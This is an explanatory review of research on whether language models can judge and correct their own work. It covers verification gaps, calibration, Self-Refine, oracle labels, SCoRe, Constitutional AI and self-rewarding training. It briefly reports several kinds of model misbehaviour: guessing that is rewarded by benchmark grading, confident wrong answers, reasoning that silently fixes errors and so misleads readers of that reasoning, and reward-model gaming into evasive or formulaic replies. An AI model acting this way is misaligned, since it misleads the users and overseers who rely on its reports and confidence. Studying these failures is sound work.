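To see how a factual gap develops, Davidson and colleagues used language models to invent 150 facts that no model had been trained on, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. One such fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then fine-tuned models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences. From each family, they used one model with 3 to 4 billion weights and one with 11 to 14 billion.

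After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was correct. Some of the proposed cures were wrong, so a model could not do well just by agreeing. Training never included the questions themselves.

Models of every family and both sizes learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a time, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but could not name the cure itself. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout training in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

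Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to name the invented answers collapsed. Their ability to verify those answers declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models. A model can therefore recognize a correct answer that it can no longer produce, and self-evaluation relies on this kind of unused knowledge.

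The last part of the experiment showed a drawback of this persistence. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the sentences to give each question a new answer and trained the models again. The models then produced the new answer but still accepted the old one, which they call a "multi-verse" state. This happened because the new sentences named the new cure without ruling out Hoibalbali, the old one. News reports and encyclopaedias often update facts in the same way, so a model that checks its own work may well approve an answer that used to be true.

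The models learned the invented facts from short, clear sentences after pretraining, so the experiment can't show exactly how a model learns facts from ordinary web pages.

### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models from OpenAI and Google. They could not control these models' training data, so they chose facts that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, from 2002 to 2024. The pattern matched the experiment with invented facts. The models could neither produce nor verify answers about the most obscure events. With more coverage they could verify answers, and with still more they could also produce them. The models never fully reached that last stage for lottery numbers.

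For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted correct ones 80 per cent of the time and rejected false ones 88 per cent of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim separately. If its verdicts are independent, it will accept only the correct claim about 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the false claim 2.4 per cent of the time, and both or neither otherwise.

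Comparing a model's scores for judging and producing answers can be misleading, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a correct basketball score. Davidson and colleagues compared six models at low reasoning effort and found the largest difference, 39 points, in GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models. It produced practically none of the facts and scored 39 per cent on verification, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers define a corrected measure that subtracts the score available from guessing, but their comparison of model sizes reports the uncorrected difference.

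Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of true statements it accepted from 82 to 90 per cent, but it also increased the share of false ones it accepted from 36 to 39 per cent. The ratio between the two rates stayed at about 2.3, so the extra reasoning would have done almost nothing to improve a filter that used these verdicts.

The multi-verse problem appeared here too. The researchers asked the models whether a song had held a certain place in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. The models were less likely to reject a false claim if the song had held that place a week earlier or later than if it had been picked at random from the top ten.

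These results seem to conflict with the trivia results of Song and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the training data covered the trivia facts well enough for models to become as good at producing the answers as at verifying them. This may be part of the explanation, but the largest Qwen-2 model got only 41 per cent of the questions right, so it can't have learned most of the facts well. The source of the wrong answers probably matters too. Davidson and colleagues made false basketball scores by changing the real ones by up to ten points. In the trivia test, as in all self-evaluation, each model had to reject wrong answers that it had written itself and presumably rated as plausible.

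### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can pick the best of their own answers. A model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them together and chose one. The researchers compared its choice with a random pick from the same answers. This test is easier than revising an answer because the model doesn't have to write a better one.

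One study tested whether 14 models could choose answers better than random selection on mathematics, trivia, truthful question answering and following instructions. It found no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 experiments, and some models chose worse than chance. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 42.5 per cent on GSM8K with random picks and 36.6 per cent with its own. GPT-4-turbo improved from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent, which was not a significant gain.

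Jiang and colleagues assumed there was no gap and tested whether the data disproved it, so they could easily have missed a small real gain. They also sampled answers in a way that favoured the most probable ones, which left less variety to choose from. The two studies are fairly close for the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. On GSM8K, Jiang and colleagues found a gain of 2.2 points, which was not significant, and Song and colleagues found gains of 3.4 to 5.7 points. The studies disagree for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, with a loss of 3.6 points in one and a gain of 2 to 3 points from justified verdicts in the other. Whether a model has a gap seems to depend partly on how one asks it to judge.

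The models are also old, and the stronger ones tended to choose slightly better. So the study is good evidence that a model can produce good answers without having a gap, but weaker evidence about what current models can do.

Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 did noticeably better than the other models, gaining between 4 and 6 points on trivia and truthful question answering. Unlike the others, they were pretrained to restore missing or damaged passages, not just to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-token training helps models produce answers more than it helps them judge answers, but they caution that the two models were also trained on different data.

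In a further experiment, the researchers made the wrong answers easier to reject. For trivia, they replaced a model's wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a person might have a river among its options. For mathematics, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. The models chose better with these changes, and on trivia they beat random choice by a wide margin. They had much more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when the errors were their own.

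### Errors that the generator and judge share

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge will help. Suppose a generator gets 90 answers out of 100 right. A judge that accepts every answer is 90 per cent accurate, but it is useless because it catches none of the 10 wrong ones. Another judge accepts 63 of the 90 right answers and only one of the 10 wrong ones. It is only 72 per cent accurate, but 63 of the 64 answers it accepts are right.

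Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that a model is worse at judging answers that it can't improve by itself. They took strong responses to 500 difficult requests and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error into them. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete every user. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged responses, both with and without simulated user feedback that explained how to fix the error.

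To test the models' judgment, the researchers used cases in which Qwen3-8B had removed the error with feedback but not without it, so each case supplied one good revision and one bad one. Gemini 3 Flash then judged which was better. It chose the good revision 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same problem without feedback, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it had needed feedback.

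Difficulty could explain some of this difference, since a problem that one model gets wrong is probably hard for any judge. The result therefore doesn't prove that Gemini repeated its own particular mistake. It also depends on another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to decide which revisions had removed the error, though those decisions agreed well with human annotators on a sample. Either way, a model's self-evaluation is least reliable on the problems where it would be most useful.

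The same study shows that a judge can look nearly perfect on one test and do much worse on another. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original responses with the damaged ones, it preferred the original at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every kind of error. The researchers then gave it pairs of revisions by Gemini 3 Flash in which only the one written with feedback had removed the error. It preferred the correct revision in 54.6 per cent of cases, with ties counted as failures. Gemini 3 Flash, judging its own revisions, scored 54.4 per cent. The revisions differed in style as well as correctness, which made them harder to compare.

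Judging an answer several times helps less when the judge repeats its errors. For example, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones would accept 54 of 60 right answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones, so 82 per cent of the answers it accepts would be right. If we keep only the answers it accepts three times in a row, and its errors are independent each time, about 44 right answers and one wrong one remain, and accuracy rises to 98 per cent. If it makes the same errors every time, the same 66 answers remain and accuracy stays at 82 per cent.

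Real judges fall somewhere in between. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking one model for a verdict gave only weakly correlated scores. For the largest Qwen-2 model, accepting an answer only if it passed three such tests raised the gap to 3.7 points, a modest but worthwhile gain over the 2.5 points from the best single test.

A judge from another company may have some different blind spots, but others will be shared. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same wrong verdict 1.3 to 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The highest figure was for false statements about the S&P 500, a subject on which both models were usually right.

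Using a stronger judge helps too. Song and colleagues found that the gap generally grew with the judge's capability, but a stronger judge didn't remove the problem. When they trained a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion weights on answers approved by the 72-billion version, the smaller model settled on wrong answers to some questions because the larger one had accepted them. This did not happen when they used the answer key as the judge. Developers therefore need an outside check to measure how often a judge accepts their generator's wrong answers before they rely on it.

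## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes?

A model can find and fix some of its own mistakes, most reliably when it can check an answer piece by piece or when training on known answers has taught it to reconsider. To do this, it has to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and correct the wrong ones without introducing errors into the right ones. In several early experiments, researchers told the model which answers were wrong, so the results overstated what it could do alone.

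### Confidence and calibration

A calibrated model is right about 90 per cent of the time when it gives an answer with 90 per cent confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent. If it gets 35 of the first 50 right and 30 of the second, it is overconfident by 20 points on the first group and calibrated on the second, so its average calibration error is 10 points.

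A well-calibrated model may still be unable to find its mistakes. If a model assigned 75 per cent confidence to each of 100 answers and got 75 right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the 25 wrong ones.

In the best-known early test, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model answer a question and then classify its own answer as true or false. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Larger models did better, and they improved further when they were shown several of their own answers before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were fairly good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new ones.

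More recent models can still badly misjudge how much to trust their answers. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old, and the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4 was right 23 per cent of the time, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, but its confidence averaged 88 per cent. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 per cent of the time, but its confidence averaged only 67 per cent.

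GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right across all versions of the matching task (−0.015), although it looked almost perfectly calibrated, with 63 per cent accuracy and 64 per cent confidence. In that respect it resembled the model that reports 75 per cent confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were on average more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation, and at 0.12 it was weak.

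These figures are weak evidence of how often models are overconfident in general. Lee used only three texts, chosen to run against stereotype. A model that correctly believed formal prose usually comes from adults would look overconfident on them, even if it was well calibrated on ordinary writing. The study does show that a model's confidence may stay high when a question is misleading, which is when a warning would be most useful.

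### Why training can reward guessing

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. If a model gives a 90 per cent probability to continuations that turn up only 60 per cent of the time, lowering that probability improves its predictions of the training text. Later training may undo this calibration. Lee cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that supervised fine-tuning tends to keep confidence calibrated, while reinforcement learning tends to make models overconfident.

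*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers grade answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore favour models that always guess.

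They propose announcing a confidence threshold, t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right then expects this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake loses 3 points. A model that is 90 per cent confident has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and should answer, while one that is 60 per cent confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. This scoring rewards a model for using its confidence, but someone still needs an answer key to award the points.

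Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to be less overconfident and to decline tasks they can't do reliably. In Lee's study, GPT-4o, from 2024, was overconfident by 60 points and never declined to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company two years later, was overconfident by one point and refused to match the texts in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous writing sample. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, never declined, so the improvement doesn't come automatically with newer models.

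### Signals of correctness inside the network

A model may contain information about its mistakes that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. As it processes text, it computes many numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right.

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and often reach several provisional answers on the way. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict which of these were correct. Its predictions were highly accurate and its scores well calibrated, and in some cases it worked before the model had finished writing the answer. The models often kept working after they had found the right answer. Using the probe to decide when to stop cut the number of tokens they wrote by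 24 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

The probe learned to recognise correctness from answers that researchers had already marked, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can read the signal for itself. It does suggest that missing knowledge isn't always the reason models misjudge their own work. Experiments on introspection address whether models have any real access to their internal states.

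### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model to write a draft, critique it and revise it in a loop, without changing the model's weights.

1. The model receives a task and writes a first draft.
2. It receives the task and the draft, and writes feedback that names a specific fault and proposes a remedy.
3. It receives the task, all earlier drafts and all earlier feedback, and writes a new draft.
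4. The second and third steps repeat until the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough or the loop reaches a fixed limit, here four rounds.

In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then wrote in its feedback that the loop was slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's revised conversational replies beat its first drafts in 74.6 per cent of comparisons, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent.

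The quality of the feedback mattered a great deal on some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. The prompts contained examples of useful feedback, so people had supplied part of the standard for judging the work.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent, and GPT-3.5 did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. The models could apparently fix some of their mistakes but did not notice them.

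### What happens without the answer key

Other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction in reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that several of these gains depended on *oracle labels*, meaning that the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model got another try only when its answer was wrong, so revising could raise its accuracy but never lower it.

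Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with the labels and then without them. Without them, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Model and test | First answer | After review with oracle labels | After two reviews without them |
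|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing could account for most of the improvement that GPT-3.5 showed with labels on CommonSenseQA. The test offers five options per question, and the model's first answer was wrong on 24.2 per cent of questions. Suppose it had then picked at random from the options it had not yet tried, up to twice, and the experimenters had stopped it as soon as it was right. It would have found the right answer to half of those questions, raising its score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent. The reported score with labels was 89.7 per cent.

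Without labels, the result depends on a balance between repairs and damage. If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ab

A model with 60 per cent accuracy gains from reviewing its answers if it corrects wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4, at 95.5 per cent, would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it changed right ones. Reviewing every answer is therefore a poor strategy for a model that is usually right, unless it can tell which answers need correcting.

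GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers when asked to look for problems in them. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues suspect that on CommonSenseQA, the request pushed the model towards another option that also seemed relevant. They tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none made the final answers more accurate than the first ones.

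Huang and colleagues found that a study can also overstate the benefit of self-correction by giving the model more instructions for revising than for writing the first draft. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write a text that used a long list of given words. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better prompt for the first draft, the model included 81.8 per cent of the words in that draft, and revision reduced this to 75.1 per cent.

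Tests of self-correction can also mislead by ignoring the extra computation it uses. Having three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7 to 83.0 per cent, using nine responses per question. But taking the most common of nine independent answers, a method called *self-consistency*, gave 88.2 per cent. A fair test therefore has to compare self-correction with the same number of independent attempts.

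### Detecting, locating and correcting

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into noticing that a solution is wrong, finding the faulty step and repairing it. A model can be good at one of these and still fail to correct itself. Li tested three models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and reported that the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek-Chat got 94 per cent of the problems right and repaired 16.7 per cent of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66.4 per cent right and repaired 26.8 per cent, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70.4 per cent right and repaired 29.1 per cent.

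Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. A model can easily fix an arithmetic slip on a second look, but if it misunderstood the question, it will probably do so again. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that a model judges answers less well on problems it can't fix by itself. But the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The models also sorted their own errors into types, and their sorting is hard to rely on in a study of whether they understand those errors. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are at least two years old, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for today's strongest models.

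Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5 per cent of its wrong solutions as wrong, and Claude 3 Haiku only 10.1 per cent. A model that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent, so these figures don't measure how well a model tells wrong solutions from right ones. The correction test also used only wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether a model would change right answers to wrong ones.

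Models seem to be particularly weak at finding the faulty step. Tyen and colleagues had reported that models can repair an error when told where it is, but struggle to find it. Li instead gave each model its own guess about the location as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8 to 15.5 per cent and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1 to 12.8, probably because many of the guesses were wrong. Li states that the hints hurt all three models, but in Li's results DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight errors with hints and five without.

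Small models may struggle to correct their mistakes even when they are shown the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. When a model got a question wrong, it saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote a hint that was not allowed to reveal that answer, and then tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, and gains tended to be smaller when the hints were longer. Many of the hints were too general or contradicted themselves. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its mistake when it has the answer is unlikely to do so without it. That is reasonable for models of this size, but they don't claim it holds for much larger ones.

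### Tasks on which review helps

On some tasks, newer models benefit from reviewing their work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models released mostly in 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without telling them whether their first answers were right.

The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. Each puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false". The solver must find values that satisfy every condition. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them only requires testing each condition. After review, accuracy rose from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent for Mistral Large, from 78.6 to 92.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 97 to 100 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 per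 cent of the puzzles.

These models could therefore benefit from an easy check, unlike most of the older base models, which gained little from checking their sudoku solutions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose answers are hard to check, the numbers of corrections and new mistakes were much closer. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed wrong answers to right ones on 10.6 per cent of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 9.3 per cent, a net gain of only 1.3 percentage points.

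Stav and colleagues also compared 23 kinds of problem in the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other language models rated how easy each kind was to check and how much reasoning it needed. Review tended to help more on problems rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and on those rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). It raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and lowered them by 4.3 points on recommending films.

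A model can also revise its work largely regardless of whether anything is wrong with it. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7 per cent of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

These results don't refute Huang and colleagues, because Stav and colleagues did not compare review with an equal number of fresh attempts. On SAT, the review prompt also told the model to check every condition one by one, which the first prompt had not done. Stav and colleagues avoided adding new facts about the task, but a first prompt that asked for the same check might have produced part of the gain. Still, the gain on SAT was large and the damage small, so the models were probably finding real errors.

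### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models on the same error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, in two places. The error appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

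Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message but only 20 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models without reasoning training.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. It raised the accuracy of one version of DeepSeek-V3 from 56.7 to 90.2 per cent, almost as high as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models already had the knowledge to correct the errors but tended to continue without doing so.

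Tsui traces this blind spot to training examples. People who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. In the ordinary fine-tuning collections Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 of these examples, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. The model became better at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics, so it had apparently learned a general habit of reconsidering.

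Tsui also compared the activations of two small models when they processed an error in their own reply and when they processed one in the user's message. The average difference was consistent across tasks. Subtracting this difference while the model read its own error made the model correct itself more often, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size generally had little effect. The word "Wait" hardly changed the difference, so the word must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that earlier methods don't explain why writing a token makes a model less able to detect the error in it.

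The figure of 64.5 per cent comes from planted errors, which are often ones the model would not have made. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have had the knowledge to catch more, but the result suggests that changing who seems to have made an error won't fix most real mistakes.

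Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They kept a wrong claim identical and changed only whether it appeared in the model's own reasoning, a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model named and rejected the claim more often when it appeared outside the model's own reasoning, by 23 to 93 percentage points. But the final answers did not become more accurate. The models had often worked out the right answer anyway, without mentioning that the earlier claim was wrong.

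Someone reading such reasoning to see whether a model has noticed its errors could easily be misled, because the model may correct an error without comment. The label's effect is also a limited safeguard. The models rarely adopted a wrong claim just because it came from outside, but a single instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed that resistance.

### Training a model to correct itself

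If self-correction depends on training, developers can try to teach it directly. Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the model answers a question, is asked to review its answer, and writes a second one. A program computes the rewards by comparing both answers with the known solution. After training, the model reviews its work without a known solution to check it against.

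Rewarding only correct answers can fail to teach a model to fix its own mistakes, because the model can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Training on examples of successful corrections can also fail, because the model learns to fix the mistakes in those examples, which may differ from the ones it makes later.

SCoRe therefore works in two stages. The first rewards good second answers while keeping the model's first answers close to what they were before training, so that there is still something to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the second answer earns

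r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong one wrong earns 0 and spoiling a right one costs 2. The model thus has a reason to change its wrong answers and an equally clear reason to leave the right ones alone.

On a benchmark of competition mathematics, a Gemini model's accuracy originally fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent when it reviewed its answers. After training with SCoRe, reviewing raised its accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. The often-quoted improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between a loss of 11.2 points and a gain of 4.4, so most of it came from the model no longer making its answers worse.

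Later reasoning models learn something similar without separate practice in reviewing. Training rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for correct final answers, and long reasoning with frequent corrections helped it reach them. Tsui tested two smaller models that had learned from 600,000 examples of such reasoning, and found that their blind spots were on average 84.1 per cent smaller than those of the models they were based on. On two of three problem sets, the larger model recovered from errors in its own reply slightly more often than from the same errors in a user's message. On the third, which contained very easy questions, it still recovered less often from errors in its own reply.

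In both cases the standard came from outside the model, as verifiable rewards during training. The model applies what it learned to problems with no answer key, but it is less clear how far the skill extends beyond the kinds of problem that had one. The skill also makes a separate review less useful, because a model that already corrects itself while reasoning leaves fewer errors to find. This may be why the Gemini Pro models gained so little from review in the tests by Stav and colleagues.

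### Test-time Recursive Thinking

*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines fresh attempts with self-criticism. In each round, the model writes one or more solutions, each with a different strategy. It selects the best solution so far, compares the others with it and adds what went wrong to a list of things to avoid. The next round starts with this list, and the model's weights don't change.

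Zhuang and colleagues report that two openly available models reached 100 per cent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Taking the most common of 64 independent answers to each problem already solved 29 of the 30 problems with one model and 28 with the other, so the gain was one or two problems. Each model also missed one problem in one of three repeated runs. The researchers call the mathematics results preliminary.

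The programming results are stronger evidence. On 203 difficult problems, the loop raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 63.5 to 73.9 per cent and that of o3 from 57.1 to 71.9. Both models scored higher with it than with a rival method that combined earlier solutions over the same number of rounds. But with o4-mini, 15 per cent of the problems went from solved to unsolved.

On the programming tests, the improvement depended partly on feedback from outside the model, although Zhuang and colleagues describe it as occurring "without external feedback". The model wrote test cases for its programs, a computer ran them, and the model used the results to choose between solutions. New strategies and the list of failures added 3.0 points for o4-mini and 4.5 for o3, while running the tests added 7.4 and 10.3. So about 70 per cent of each model's gain came from the step that used the computer's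 results.

Running a program is an outside check on whether it crashes, how long it takes and what it outputs. Judging whether the output is correct requires a test, and here the model wrote the test from its own reading of the problem. If it misread the problem, the program and the test could contain the same mistake.

This happened on a problem about changing one sequence of zeros and ones into another at the lowest cost. For four rounds, o4-mini wrote programs that passed most of its own tests but failed the official ones. The programs didn't account for the fact that temporarily changing a correct digit could lower the cost of the other changes. In the fifth round, o4-mini tried a strategy that allowed for this and solved the problem.

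## Can a model train on its own verdicts and get better?

A model can get better by training on its own verdicts, at least for a while. In published experiments, models have followed instructions better and solved many more mathematics problems after a few rounds of this training. The gains tend to level off, and in one experiment they reversed. Despite the term "self-rewarding", people have also helped set the standard for judging by writing principles, ranking examples, or choosing problems whose answers a program can easily compare.

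### Judging by written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful replies. They wrote 16 principles and had a model apply them, instead of asking people to label replies as harmful.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When a prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the reply to address the criticism. It wrote that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its new reply advised against it. The model revised its reply to each of 182,831 prompts four times. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers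 then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. For large models, leaving them out made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were, so most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to remove harmful content.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned assistant wrote two replies to each prompt. The researchers gave a separate *feedback model* both replies and one principle for choosing between them, such as which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. They labelled each pair with the probabilities the model assigned to the two replies, for example 80 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. They then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement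 learning.

Constitutional AI is therefore only partly self-evaluation. The assistant revised its own replies, but the judge in the second stage was usually a different model. People supplied the principles, some examples of how to apply them, and every label for helpfulness. Still, 16 short principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that would normally be needed.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, but the comparison probably overstated its advantage. The researchers told these workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections over the one that dodged the question. The workers who supplied the older labels had no such instruction, and their choices had trained the other assistant to be evasive.

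Too much training made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The reward model evidently gave such replies high scores. The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Bai and colleagues trained their reward model once and then kept it fixed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both generator and judge, so that training could improve it in both roles. Each round of their method has six steps.

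1. A fixed model writes new requests, imitating examples that people wrote.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5 three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the request if their scores are equal.
5. Training makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.
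6. The updated model becomes the generator and judge for the next round.

The scoring instructions, or *rubric*, award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

The fifth step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It gives each answer the score

β × log(new probability / old probability)

where the old probability comes from the model before this round of training. If the better answer scores a and the worse one scores b, training tries to raise 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), the formula that reward models use to predict human choices. At first both scores are 0 and the formula gives 50 per cent. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, a − b is about 0.14 and the formula gives about 53 per cent.

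The researchers applied the method to Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. In the first of three rounds, which involved no self-reward, they fine-tuned the model on 3,200 requests with answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the verdicts that agreed with the human ranking. The next two rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs of answers that the model itself had scored.

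| | After round 1 (human examples) | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
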